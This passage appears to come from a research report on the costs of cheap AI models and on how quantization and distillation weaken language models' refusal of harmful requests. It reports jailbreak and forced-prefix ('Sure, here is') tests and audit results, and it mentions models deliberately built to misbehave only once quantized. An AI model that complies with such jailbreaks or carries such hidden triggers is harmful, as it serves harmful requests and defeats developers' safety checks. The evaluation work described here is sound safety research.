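For example, a task that needs 20,000 input tokens and 5,000 output tokens costs $0.0045 per attempt on GPT-6 Luna, which charges $0.10 and $0.50 per million. The stronger GPT-6 Sol charges $2 and $10, so each attempt costs $0.09. Counting only tokens, Luna is cheaper even if it needs 19 attempts. But if someone spends a minute checking each attempt, at a dollar a minute, the task costs $1.09 with Sol if it succeeds the first time, and about $2.01 with Luna if it needs two tries. This is roughly why Jon Gordner, who runs the startup Comment.io, told NPR that a cheaper model isn't worth it if his team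 then spends weeks fixing its mistakes.

PitchBook's measure gives buyers a reason to care about reliability, but it counts every refusal, even a correct one, as a failed attempt because no task is completed. A model that randomly refuses one in ten harmless requests needs an average of 1.11 attempts to complete one, so over-refusal raises the cost per completed request by 11%. Roytburg reports that OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, has said she would like business customers to pay only for completed work. Under that kind of pricing, the developer too would lose money each time the model refused, unless the contract made an exception.

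### The cost-performance frontier

A model is on the cost-performance frontier if no other model is at least as good on both price and capability and better on at least one. Gundlach and colleagues restricted their main estimate to models on this frontier, reasoning that a buyer who wants to save money will pick the cheapest model at a given level of performance.

The table shows four invented models. Model A is a company's original, and someone else made a 4-bit copy of it that costs less and no longer refuses many of the requests that Model A refuses. Models B and C come from rivals.

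| Model | Price per million tokens | Capability score | Refusal rate | On the frontier for price and capability? | On the frontier with refusal added? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $3.00 | 65 | 90% | Yes | Yes |
| A, 4-bit copy | $1.20 | 64 | 65% | Yes | Yes |
| B | $1.50 | 62 | 92% | No | Yes |
| C | $4.00 | 60 | 85% | No | No |

On price and capability alone, the 4-bit copy looks like a bargain, because it costs 60% less than the original and scores only one point lower on capability. It is also cheaper and more capable than B, so B is no longer on the frontier. A buyer using the chart therefore no longer has a reason to choose B, even though B refuses harmful requests far more reliably.

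With refusal as a third axis, B returns to the frontier because no other model refuses as often. C stays off it because A is cheaper, more capable and better at refusing. Adding a measure can bring models onto the frontier but can't remove any unless models tie. The buyer still has to decide how much refusal is worth. Someone who insists on a refusal rate of at least 85% would choose B over the 4-bit copy, paying 30 cents more per million tokens and giving up two points of capability. A fair comparison would also need over-refusal as a fourth measure.

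### What the published rankings measure

Real price charts look much like the version without refusal. OpenAI announced its July price cuts with a chart from Artificial Analysis, an independent company that tests models, plotting a score called the Intelligence Index against cost per task. As 江 describes it, Luna scored above 50 at about five cents a task. Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash scored similarly but cost more, and DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than most leading models but scored about 44. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then wrote that the company wanted to offer the best "price/intelligence tradeoff" at every tier.

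The Intelligence Index combines tests of coding, office tasks, science and general knowledge. Version 4.0, released in January 2026, had ten tests, none of which measured whether a model refuses harmful requests. One test, AA-Omniscience, bears on calibration because it penalizes a wrong answer to a factual question more heavily than an answer of "I don't know". A model that becomes overconfident after compression should therefore lose some points, but they are a small part of the overall score, and a gain in coding could easily hide the loss.

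Economists have used similar measures. Du drew a price-quality frontier for 318 models on sale in March 2026, using a blended price and a quality score from 0 to 100. Only two models were on it, both from the company Liquid and priced at one cent per million tokens. The method rewards quality per dollar, so a nearly free model can rank above a much better one. *Developments in Artificial Intelligence markets*, an OECD working paper, finds that quality-adjusted prices are falling. Buyers who rely on these charts will learn almost nothing about refusal, though a bank or hospital can run its own safety tests.

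### What buyers weigh besides price

Not every buyer chooses the cheapest model. In December 2025, Tunguz (2025) described demand on OpenRouter, a service that sells access to many models through one account, as only weakly sensitive to price. In early 2026, according to the data firm YipitData (2026), large companies still preferred premium models, and the effective prices they paid had barely changed. By August, however, Tunguz found that six models carried 80% of OpenRouter's volume, with about 77% of the best model's performance at 2.5% of the price of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. OpenRouter attracts developers who like to switch models, so the shift to cheaper models is probably smaller in the rest of the market.

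Anthropic, which presents itself as a safety-focused company, is the best candidate for a safety premium. Roytburg reports that Anthropic's customers paid an effective 90 cents per million tokens in September, nearly twice OpenAI's 48 cents. Even so, 44.8% of the businesses on Ramp paid Anthropic in October, compared with 40.6% for OpenAI. Some of these customers may be paying for safety, but prices alone aren't enough to separate that explanation from others. Anthropic's models are also very good at coding, and engineering teams account for 72% of the AI spending that Ramp can assign to a department. PitchBook attributes the premium to the work that the models complete.

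Many buyers worry about security, especially with Chinese models. In a November 20, 2026 report, the Republican chairs of two US House committees called American companies' growing use of these models a security risk and recommended barring them from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. Ramp's figures suggest that few businesses pay for such models so far. Open models, including Chinese ones, are used by 3.6% of businesses, or 6.4% of those that spend anything on AI. Ramp thinks the true figure is lower, because its count includes every customer of the routing platforms, which also sell closed models.

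Ramp's measure also misses some use. Downloading an open model is free, so Ramp has no payment to record. Other companies use open models indirectly. Tunguz notes, for example, that Cursor built its coding model Composer 2.5 by further training the Chinese model Kimi K2.5, so a business that pays for Cursor may be using a Chinese model without having chosen one.

The security objections also have little to do with refusal. NPR reports that many American companies use Chinese models through hosts in the United States, which keeps their data in the country. This addresses the worry about data but does not change which requests the models refuse. A ban based on national origin would push buyers towards American models, but it would not address the risk from badly quantized American models.

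Government purchasing rules could require models to have certain safety properties, and one rule already partly covers calibration. A US executive order of July 2025 required federal agencies to buy only language models that, among other things, acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The order mainly addressed political bias and set no minimum refusal rate. A model that is honest about its uncertainty but helps users commit fraud could presumably satisfy it.

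Developers have reasons to protect safety even if buyers don't ask for it. In its prospectus, Anthropic warns investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and lists its chief executive's reputation as another risk (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Public failures can also embarrass developers. In October, Rike and Buchanan reported that the child-safety group Common Sense Media had given OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens an F. Companies whose names are on the product bear these risks, while a stranger who uploads a 4-bit copy bears hardly any.

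It's unclear how much developers would give up to avoid such costs. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the prospectus as playing down Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, and notes that the company won't slow its development unless the rest of the industry does too. A prospectus is written to attract investors, so it may understate what the company would do. But it suggests that Anthropic doesn't expect investors to pay much extra for caution.

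Refusal matters most where the public can type anything into a model, and that kind of use seems to be growing. Customer service and support teams accounted for 13.3% of the spending that Ramp could classify in October, up from 0.8% in June. Kharazian thinks chatbots may be part of the reason and expects this work to rely on cheaper, faster models. A company could damage its reputation if its chatbot gave a customer dangerous instructions, so these buyers have more reason than most to test refusals, but it is unknown whether they do.

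### The missing data

Surveys of buyers mostly cover returns. In a Bain survey of nearly 1,000 companies, 40% reported that AI had reduced their costs by less than 10%, according to Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026). Altman called the complaint about cost "the most fair criticism of AI so far." These results explain why companies are looking for cheaper models, but they don't show whether buyers would pay more for a model that refuses more harmful requests, or pay to avoid one.

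Some of the data needed to estimate this already exist. Gundlach and colleagues estimated how the price of running a benchmark depends on a model's performance and the date. A study of demand would instead estimate how each model's share of tokens depends on its price, capability, speed, refusal rate and over-refusal rate. The estimated effect of the refusal rate would show whether buyers reward refusal, ignore it or select against it.

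Such a study would need refusal scores for every model from the same test. It would also have to separate the effect of refusal on buyers' choices from the effect of brand, since a company known for safety may also be known for models that write good code. Researchers could avoid the second problem with an experiment that offers business customers pairs of models differing only in price and safety scores and records which they choose. No one seems to have published either kind of study.

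Even a good study of paid use would miss many compressed models. Someone who downloads a 4-bit copy of a model and runs it on a laptop doesn't pay for tokens, so that choice never appears in Ramp's or OpenRouter's data.

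## What quantization does to refusal

Researchers test whether a 4-bit copy of a model still refuses harmful requests by giving the copy and the original the same requests and comparing how often each refuses. In most comparisons the refusal rate changes by no more than a few percentage points, but some copies refuse far less often than their originals, and a few refuse more often.

### Builds that kept their quality but not their refusals

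In June 2026, Kadadekar reported the largest losses in refusal. The study covers 51 combinations of model and format, using six models with roughly 1 to 7 billion weights: two sizes of Llama-3.2, two sizes of Qwen2.5, plus Phi-2 and Mistral-7B. Forty combinations use llama.cpp's formats, from 16 bits per weight down to about 2. The other 11 are 4-bit builds, five made with AWQ and six with GPTQ.

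Each combination answered 735 prompts that tested quality and 468 that tested safety. The main quality score was BERTScore, which measures how closely a reply matches a reference answer in meaning. The safety prompts included jailbreak prompts, as well as harmful instructions from AdvBench, a public dataset.

Kadadekar counted a build as a hidden danger if its quality score fell by no more than 2 points while its refusal rate fell by at least 10. Nine builds met this test. A tenth, Mistral-7B at Q2_K, missed it because its quality score fell by 2.1 points.

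| Model | Format | Change in quality score (points) | Change in refusal rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | AWQ | +8.3 | −61.8 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | GPTQ | 0.0 | −20.9 |
| Mistral-7B | AWQ | −1.5 | −15.9 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Q3_K_S | +1.0 | −13.6 |
| Mistral-7B | GPTQ | −0.3 | −12.3 |
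| Qwen2.5-7B | Q2_K | +2.4 | −12.3 |
| Mistral-7B | Q2_K | −2.1 | −11.4 |

The GPTQ-quantized version of Llama-3.2-1B refused harmful requests 68 percentage points less often than the original. Someone comparing only quality scores would have chosen the quantized version, because it scored higher.

The table shows seven of the 11 AWQ and GPTQ builds. Both builds of Qwen2.5-1.5B lost quality as well as refusals, so a quality check would have caught them. The two builds of Qwen2.5-7B seem to be the only ones that did not degrade.

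The llama.cpp formats did much less harm until the bit width became very low. With Google's Gemma 3 12B as the AI judge, the largest change in any build's refusal rate was 2.7 points at both Q5_K_M and Q4_K_M, 8.2 at Q3_K_S and 16.4 at Q2_K, compared with 51.4 for GPTQ and 56.8 for AWQ. Although the changes at Q4_K_M were small, Kadadekar rejected one of the six builds in that format.

These figures don't quite match the table, where one GPTQ build loses 68 points. The table apparently counts typical refusal phrases, while the judge assesses the whole reply. A 51-point loss would still be very large, but the counting method matters, since the two methods gave refusal rates 65 points apart for one Mistral build.

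As a further check, Kadadekar had a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4, relabel 11,470 answers. Its labels matched Gemma's on 89.9% of them, and all ten builds stayed in the same category. The losses are therefore unlikely to result from one judge's errors, although both judges are language models and could make the same mistakes.

### Why quality scores gave no warning

BERTScore and refusal rose and fell together in three of Kadadekar's models and moved in opposite directions in the other three.

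One explanation is that there are two kinds of failure. When rounding damages a model generally, as it did Qwen2.5-1.5B, quality and refusal fall together, so they correlate positively. In Llama-3.2-1B, the quality score rose while refusals fell sharply, so they correlate negatively. Pooling the models gives an average that describes neither, an effect known as Simpson's paradox.

The other explanation is chance. Each model had fewer than ten builds, most of which barely differed from the original, so one or two extreme builds can determine whether the correlation is positive or negative.

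An 8-point rise in quality is also odd, because rounding can't add knowledge. The Llama builds may have scored higher only because their replies were closer in length or format to the reference answers, in which case the score was a poor measure even of quality.

### Why changed answers don't always change the refusal rate

A quantized model can give different answers to many prompts and still refuse just as often overall. Kaya measured this in November 2026 on Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B. Each model always chose its most likely next token, so running the same weights twice produced identical replies.

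The 8-bit copies of the three models predicted ordinary text almost exactly as well as the originals, but only 8%, 35% and 7% of their replies matched the originals' token for token. An automated judge's verdict changed on 9.6%, 10.1% and 3.0% of prompts. However, the overall rate of harmful replies moved by no more than 1.2 percentage points in any model, which is within the range of chance.

This happens because some decisions are close to a tie. *The Vulnerability Window* (2026), a paper on models that judge other models' replies, gives a formula for how often quantization changes a decision:

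P(flip) = Φ(−|m| / σ)

Here m is the margin by which the original model preferred one option, σ is the typical size of the disturbance that quantization adds, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The decision changes 31% of the time if the margin is half of σ, and about 2% of the time if it is twice σ.

When two answers are almost equally likely, quantization can switch the model's choice in either direction, so the changes tend to cancel out. When Qwen2.5-7B acted as the judge, quantizing it to 4 bits changed 6.37% of its decisions, but 94 changed in one direction and 96 in the other, so its accuracy hardly moved. *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (2026) also found that the changes were concentrated among uncertain answers. In one model, 90% of the answers that changed at Q4_K_M came from the 16% of test questions where the original model gave its top answer a probability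 below 70%.

Quantization shifts the refusal rate only if more answers change in one direction than the other, so two models with similar numbers of changed answers can be affected differently. In one of Kaya's tests, the 4-bit copy of Llama-3.2-3B changed the verdict on 104 of 562 prompts, 52 in each direction. The 4-bit copy of Qwen2.5-3B changed the verdict on 101 prompts, but 68 became harmful and only 33 became harmless, a net increase of 35 harmful replies, or 6.2 percentage points.

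For the same reason, a request that the original refuses and the quantized copy answers is very weak evidence that quantization caused the change. Random sampling produces such differences even without quantization. When Kaya ran the same 16-bit weights twice with sampling turned on, the verdict differed on 15% of prompts for Qwen2.5-3B and 19% for Llama-3.2-3B.

### Two 4-bit builds that shifted in opposite directions

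The 6.2-point shift came from a test of how easily someone could bypass a refusal. Kaya gave each model a harmful request and the first eight tokens of a compliant reply, then checked whether the model continued it. Qwen2.5-3B continued with harmful content 18.0% of the time at 16 bits and 24.2% at 4 bits. The other two models showed no significant change.

Kaya also labelled 400 pairs of replies by hand, without knowing which build had produced which. The shift was much larger by these labels, at 19.4 points, though with a wide margin of error (6.0 to 33.4). Much of the gap comes from the 128-token limit on replies, which cut off 85% of the 4-bit replies. Many of these had opened with a warning and begun to comply. Kaya counted a reply as compliant if it had clearly begun to deliver the harmful content, while the judge tended to count it only if the content itself appeared.

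In another test, the models began their own replies to 400 jailbreak prompts. This time Llama-3.2-3B changed, becoming more cautious. It complied with 45.0% of the prompts at 16 bits and 34.8% at 4 bits. The 4-bit copy stopped complying with 54 prompts and started complying with 13 others. The 8-bit copy showed no significant change. The 4-bit copy also refused more of the harmless requests written in the same style, 15.2% compared with 9.5%.

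Qwen3-4B's results show that a small test can be misleading. On an initial set of 200 jailbreak prompts, the 4-bit copy's compliance rate was 10 points higher than the original's. On the 400 new prompts, the difference was only 3.8 points, which was not significant after Kaya corrected for running several statistical tests.

### The control experiment

Any disturbance as large as 4-bit rounding could have caused both shifts, or they could depend on exactly how rounding changed each weight. Kaya distinguished between these explanations by adding artificial errors to the original models.

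1. Subtracting the original weights from the 4-bit weights gives the rounding error. Kaya added this error to the original and stored the result at 16 bits. Both shifts reappeared, so they came from the changed weights and not from the software that runs 4-bit models.
2. Kaya then replaced the real error with six random ones of the same size. Three were shuffled versions of the real error, and three were random noise.
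3. Next, Kaya reversed the real error, so that every weight that rounding had raised went down by the same amount, and the other way round.
4. Finally, Kaya added half the real error, and then twice the real error.

| Error added to the original weights | Qwen2.5-3B: change in harmful continuations (points) | Llama-3.2-3B: change in compliance with jailbreaks (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Real error, in the 4-bit build | +6.2 | −10.3 |
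| Real error, stored at 16 bits | +4.8 | −10.7 |
| Random errors, average of six | +0.4 | −1.1 |
| Real error reversed | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Half the real error | +2.7 | −5.8 |
| Twice the real error | +10.7 | −17.8 |

Random errors of the same size had almost no effect on average, so the size of the disturbance alone doesn't explain why Qwen2.5-3B became easier to bypass. Reversing the real rounding error reversed the estimated effect, and enlarging it made the effect stronger. The reversed builds didn't differ significantly from the originals, but they differed clearly from the real 4-bit builds. This is good evidence that the direction of each shift depends on the particular pattern of rounding.

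The evidence is less clear for Llama-3.2-3B. Its six random builds ranged from 7.3 points less compliant to 6.5 points more, so a random error can also move a model by several points. The three shuffled errors lowered compliance by 4.8 points on average, nearly half the real effect. With only six random builds, it's hard to say how much of Llama's shift would also have happened with a random error.

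A standard check may also give little warning that refusal has changed. The build with half the error predicted text almost as well as the original, losing only 0.005 in log-likelihood per token, but its compliance rate on jailbreak prompts was already 5.8 points lower.

Different quantization methods round the same weights differently, and they produced different shifts. AWQ reproduced Qwen's shift (+4.8 points) but not Llama's (+1.0). Llama.cpp's Q4_K_M format shifted neither model significantly (−1.2 and +2.5 points), although it changed the verdict on 15.8% and 11.5% of prompts. Q4_K_M uses 5 bits per weight here, slightly more than the 4.5 of the main builds. The extra bits don't explain why it didn't shift Qwen significantly, because another 5-bit-per-weight build made Qwen continue harmful replies 4.1 points more often.

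The builds that lost the most general ability weren't the ones whose harmful continuations changed most. MXFP4, a 4-bit floating-point format, hurt Qwen2.5-3B's text prediction more than any other working build did, but the model's harmful continuations fell by only 0.7 points.

### The refusal direction and the first few tokens

The direction in a model's activations that carries refusal survives quantization well. Kadadekar measured the cosine similarity between the direction before and after quantization, where 1 means identical, and found that it stayed above 0.97 in every quantized build, including those that had stopped refusing. *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Chhabra and Khalili, 2025) had reported similarities above 0.99, but its AWQ builds used 8 bits, so those results provide little evidence about 4-bit models.

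Cosine similarity can show that the refusal direction is intact, but not how far a harmful request pushes the model along it. Kaya also measured that distance. In the forced-reply test, the 4-bit copy of Qwen2.5-3B moved away from refusal along this direction, as expected. But one of the random-noise builds moved nearly as far without becoming noticeably more compliant. The 4-bit copy moved even further in the jailbreak test, where its behaviour didn't change significantly. The distance loosely fits the changes in behaviour, but Kaya couldn't have used it to predict which builds would change.

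Kadadekar's other internal measurements, on 17 versions of the models, were no more useful for finding dangerous builds. Neither the model's uncertainty about its first token nor changes in its confidence separated those builds from the rest. The neurons that responded most differently to harmful and harmless prompts had 1.39 times as much rounding error as others, but this was just as true of the safe builds, so it can't explain why only some builds failed. Seventeen versions are too few to rule out a weak relationship.

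Models may keep recognizing danger after quantization even if their replies change. *Silent Alarm* (Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues, 2026) looked for words related to danger in a model's internal state just before it began to reply, and measured how often a dangerous prompt produced a stronger signal than a harmless one that sounded alarming. For Qwen3-4B this was 97% of the time, and 4-bit quantization lowered it by less than half a percentage point. For Qwen3-1.7B it fell from about 90% to 85%. None of the ordinary models tested became noticeably more harmful, though, so the results don't show what goes wrong when quantization does make a model more harmful.

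A more promising explanation involves the first few tokens of a reply. Safety training teaches many models to refuse with a few stock phrases, and Kadadekar's dangerous builds tended to lose them. In the GPTQ build of Llama-3.2-1B, the share of refusals that began with the most common opening fell by 34 percentage points, and the average refusal grew by 68 tokens. Across all the quantized builds, those whose openings became more varied also tended to lose more refusals (the correlation had an absolute value of 0.78). Kadadekar based a screening index partly on this pattern.

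Kaya's results also suggest that the opening words of a reply matter. When every reply to the jailbreak prompts had to begin with "Sure, here is", the difference between Llama-3.2-3B and its 4-bit copy almost disappeared, so the copy's extra caution depended on generating its own first words. For Qwen2.5-3B, the difference was already 6.8 points when Kaya forced only two tokens. With no forced tokens, the original Qwen model produced harmful replies 1.6% of the time and the 4-bit copy 4.3%.

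Rounding plausibly changes a few close decisions about how to begin a reply, and the rest of the reply follows from them. Kaya cites a study by Razan and Shivam that fits this account, in which the refusals that failed were the original model's weakest. But the account doesn't explain why the close decisions in one build mostly change in the same direction.

### Why other audits disagree

The wider evidence is more reassuring than Kadadekar's AWQ results. In *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*, Prasad and Pal (2026) found that 4-bit AWQ lowered the success rate of attacks or left it unchanged in seven of nine models. The clearest exception was SmolLM3-3B, where the rate rose from 18.5% to 36.0%. It was already the least safe model before quantization. Prosvirnin and colleagues saw almost no change in four ordinary models with 1.7 to 9 billion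 weights. At 4 bits, the share of harmful replies stayed the same in two of them and fell by less than 2 percentage points in the other two.

Results for very small models are worse. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) tested eight models with fewer than two billion weights in NF4, a 4-bit format built into a popular software library. Four refused significantly less often, and none refused significantly more often. The largest drop in refusal rate was 18.5 points, in SmolLM2-1.7B.

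Part of the disagreement arises because a quantization method's effect depends on the model. *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability* (Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii et al., 2025) tested Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on 1,067 difficult safety questions. It compared AWQ with QUIK, which leaves the most sensitive weights unrounded, and QUIP#, which rounds weights in groups instead of one at a time.

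| Version | Safe replies, Llama-3.1-8B | Safe replies, Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Original, 16 bits | 93.1% | 84.8% |
| AWQ, 4 bits | 89.5% | 83.1% |
| QUIK, 4 bits | 93.3% | 76.4% |
| QUIP#, 4 bits | 84.4% | 79.5% |

QUIK was the safest 4-bit method for Llama and the least safe for Mistral. An auditor who tested only one of these models would have recommended a method that did badly on the other. An AI judge supplied the labels in the table, and it agreed 92% of the time with five linguists who rated some of the Llama versions. The linguists rated the original Llama 90.6% safe and its QUIK version 90.8%.

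Some audits also mix quantization with other changes. *Q-resafe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured the damage in order to test a repair. Attacks succeeded 0.3% of the time against the original Llama-2-7B-Chat and 42.4% of the time against its 4-bit AWQ build, but the AWQ test also deliberately changed how the model sampled its words, to provoke harmful replies. *Q-resafe* reports a 29.8% success rate against the original model at a high-temperature setting, which suggests a like-for-like rise of about 13 points.

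The other three methods included further training, which can weaken safety by itself. After training on ten harmless examples, the 4-bit builds of Llama-2 had attack success rates between 16.9% and 42.3%. The 8-bit builds had nearly the same rates, 15.1% to 41.7%, despite far less rounding error, which suggests that the training was the main cause. When the ten examples were harmful, the rate reached 85.3%.

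### How counting can create a loss

The easiest way to count refusals is to search for phrases such as "I cannot", but this works badly if quantization changes how a model words its refusals. Suppose a model refuses 90% of harmful requests both before and after quantization. If a phrase detector recognizes 95% of the original's refusals but only 80% of the quantized copy's, the measured rate will fall from 85.5% to 72%, even though the actual rate hasn't changed. Kadadekar's dangerous builds did vary their openings more, so some of the losses in the phrase counts may be false. They can't all be false, because the AI judge also found very large losses.

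Abbas and colleagues found that these errors can be basic. Their first detector caught only a third of the refusals in a sample that two people had labelled. The sample deliberately included refusals with a curly apostrophe and refusals that came after a long preamble, and the detector missed both kinds. A corrected version caught 80%.

Even when refusals are counted accurately, a drop in them can overstate the danger, because a model that doesn't refuse may still say nothing harmful. On average across the eight models, the refusal rate measured by the corrected detector fell by 4.7 points at 4 bits. Harmful compliance rose by only 2.6 points after Abbas and colleagues adjusted for the human labels.

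Incoherent replies can also be mistaken for compliance. In *Jagged Robustness*, Agnihotri, Xu and Vath (2026) found that Qwen3-1.7B appeared to fulfil 56.7% of unsafe requests at 16 bits and 77.6% at 4 bits, while the share of repetitive, incoherent replies rose from 3% to 42%. When asked for an insult, the 4-bit copy repeated itself about "insinuating" things. Its score on a coding test also fell from 41.5% to 9.2%, so almost any quality check would have caught this build.

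Qwen3-4B stayed coherent, and its results were more mixed. It fulfilled 14.7% of unsafe requests at 16 bits, 11.0% with AWQ and 19.0% with a simpler 4-bit method. With 300 prompts, differences of this size could easily be due to chance, and Agnihotri and colleagues gave no margins of error. Compliance with requests to deceive rose more, from 42.7% to 53.7% under the simpler method. Those requests are often morally ambiguous, so the original model may have been closer to evenly split between complying and refusing on many of them.

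### Whether the worst builds were faulty

Kadadekar's largest refusal losses look unusual next to other tests of the same models. Abbas and colleagues found that 4-bit quantization changed Llama-3.2-1B's refusal rate by only 0.4 points, while Kadadekar's AWQ and GPTQ builds of that model lost 62 and 68 points. For Llama-3.2-3B, Kadadekar's AWQ and GPTQ builds lost 21 to 23 points. In Kaya's jailbreak test, an AWQ build of the 3B model barely changed, and a GPTQ build complied 5.2 points less often than the original. The tests used different prompts and quantization settings, but gaps this large still need an explanation.

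One possibility is that quantization sometimes goes wrong. On average, Kaya's GPTQ build of Qwen2.5-3B gave each token of a normal reply a probability about 11,000 times lower than the original model did, so Kaya excluded it. Kadadekar's builds can't have failed that badly, because their replies still resembled the reference answers.

The software is another possible cause. Kadadekar ran the llama.cpp formats in one program and the AWQ and GPTQ builds in others, and the 16-bit baselines seem to have been run in llama.cpp. Chat models rely on special markers that show where a user's request begins and ends. If one program left out or changed those markers, a model might refuse less and still write good answers. Running the same 16-bit weights in each program would show whether this happened. Kaya, whose study used two programs, ran this check and found no significant difference between them.

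Until someone repeats Kadadekar's test in this way, the 68-point loss is better evidence about one build and its software than about GPTQ in general. For the person using the build, though, a faulty copy that refuses almost nothing is as dangerous as one that GPTQ damaged in the normal way, and it can still pass a quality check.

None of these losses required bad intent, but researchers have also shown that someone can deliberately build a model that behaves well at full precision and misbehaves only once quantized.

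### Larger models and ordinary use

Nearly all of these tests used models with fewer than ten billion weights. Larger models might refuse more firmly, leaving fewer refusals close enough to a tie for rounding to change. *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* tested a model with 27 billion weights, though not on refusal. Of the 19,233 questions that the original model answered with at least 90% confidence, Q4_K_M changed 4 answers and NVFP4, another 4-bit format, changed 28. If refusals behave the same way, a large model would still decline blatant requests, and any lost refusals would mainly involve borderline ones.

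The tests also differ from normal use. Kadadekar used single English prompts, so the results don't cover attacks spread over a long conversation. Kaya's main tests always took the most likely token, whereas most chat products sample at random. Prasad and Pal found that random sampling mattered more than quantization. At the highest randomness setting they tested, their measure of unstable decisions reached 53.0% for vulnerable models, even where the average success rate of attacks changed only modestly. A refusal rate based on one reply per prompt doesn't measure the risk that a user who asks the same question ten times will get at least one harmful answer.

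## What a distilled student keeps of its teacher's refusals

Quantization starts with a model that refuses and disturbs its weights slightly. Distillation trains the student on thousands of new examples, so it can change behaviour much more, but mathematics problems won't teach it to refuse. A teacher that declines every harmful request would solve them in much the same way as one that declines none. (Subliminal learning, in which a trait passes through text that has nothing to do with it, is a strange exception.)

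How the student handles harmful requests therefore depends heavily on which model the developer starts from. Harmless examples will not teach a network without safety training to refuse, and training a chat model only on helpful answers can overwrite its existing tendency to refuse. Two studies found that adding safe answers to the training data can help surprisingly little, or even make the student less safe.

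### DeepSeek's distilled models

DeepSeek's six R1-Distill models, Qwen and Llama networks with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, learned from about 800,000 samples of R1's text. During R1's own reinforcement learning, a safety reward model built from 106,000 labelled prompts scored its answers. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi point out in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) that DeepSeek documents no such training for the students. The students could have learned to refuse only from any refusals in R1's text.

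*Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (Wenjing Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) compared the six students with chat models from the same families on a Chinese safety test. One task tests whether a model recognizes risky content, using multiple-choice questions. The other asks the model risky questions and records whether it refuses and whether its reply is harmful. Each cell in the table below gives the chat model's score, then the student's.

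| Student | Risky content recognized | Questions refused | Harmful replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 51.5% → 54.4% | 59.0% → 59.0% | 15.8% → 7.1% |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 70.0% → 66.5% | 64.2% → 60.5% | 7.1% → 3.0% |
| Llama, 8 billion | 69.2% → 76.5% | 60.7% → 59.4% | 3.7% → 3.0% |
| Qwen, 14 billion | 91.6% → 81.9% | 63.9% → 59.4% | 0.0% → 1.3% |
| Qwen, 32 billion | 87.7% → 82.1% | 63.7% → 62.9% | 0.0% → 0.9% |
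| Llama, 70 billion | 87.4% → 82.6% | 52.5% → 55.1% | 6.9% → 3.5% |

Recognition of risky content, which is distinct from refusal, fell by 2.17 points on average. Refusals fell by only 1.29 points, and harmful replies became rarer. More than half of that improvement comes from the smallest student, whose counterpart was a mathematics model that gave many harmful replies. The 14- and 32-billion-parameter students did slightly worse than their chat-model counterparts. The percentages fit a test of 463 questions, so these students gave six and four harmful replies, respectively, while the chat models gave none. Discrimination was a clearer weakness, as all six students recognized it less often than their counterparts. The 7-billion-parameter student's accuracy was 36.1%, compared with 61.5% for its counterpart.

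The table may not show what distillation changed. Wenjing Zhang and colleagues treat the chat versions of Qwen and Llama as the students' starting points, but Yamaguchi and colleagues name Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B as the starting points of two students, without the "Instruct" label that marks the chat versions. If Yamaguchi and colleagues are right, those two students had little safety training to lose, and the table compares two ways of training the same network.

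The students did much worse on an English test. In *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models*, Zhexin Zhang, Loye and colleagues (2025) asked them 50 plainly worded harmful questions from AdvBench. A classifier judged 60% of the replies unsafe from the 7-billion-parameter Qwen student, 46% from the 8-billion Llama and 36% from the 32-billion Qwen.

Distillation doesn't have to produce models that refuse so little. Alibaba distilled Qwen3-8B from a much larger model and gave it no reinforcement learning of its own, yet Yamaguchi and colleagues found it refused more readily than the R1 students. Presumably its training text contained more refusals than theirs.

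Whether an R1 student refuses can depend on how it begins to reason. Yamaguchi and colleagues took prompts on which R1-Distill-Llama-8B sometimes refused and sometimes complied, depending on its reasoning trace. They cut each trace off after every sentence and had the model continue ten times from each point. In many cases the first sentence determined whether the model refused or complied.

One of these prompts requested instructions for identity theft. When the trace began by noting that someone was asking how to commit it, the average compliance score over 15 attempts was 0.00 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the trace began with the model trying to figure out how someone might commit it, the score was 0.98. The same two openings scored 0.13 and 1.00 in R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, so both students may have learned the pattern from R1. A student that starts reasoning about a harmful request as if it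 were a mathematics problem may go on to solve it. This can't be the full explanation, because another opening that had the model figuring something out scored only 0.18.

Yamaguchi and colleagues chose prompts on which the reasoning decided the outcome, so the result doesn't extend to requests that the model always refuses or always answers. GPT-OSS-20B, which OpenAI had trained to reason about safety rules before answering, reached its decision more gradually on prompts chosen the same way.

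### Harmless training on a model that already refuses

In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) started with students that already had safety training. They trained each one on Dolly-15k, a public set of ordinary instructions and answers, to match both the written answers and the probabilities of a larger teacher from the same family.

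They also varied the prompt template. They trained one version of each student with the special markers that separate a user's request from the assistant's reply, and another without them. They then ran the safety tests on every student with the markers in place, as in normal use. The table shows the share of harmful requests each student complied with.

| Student and teacher | Test | Before | Trained without markers | Trained with markers |
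|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, from Llama-3.1-8B | HarmBench | 12.2% | 29.8% | 39.8% |
| | SORRY-Bench | 26.7% | 27.4% | 30.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B, from Gemma-2-9B | HarmBench | 11.6% | 14.3% | 19.6% |
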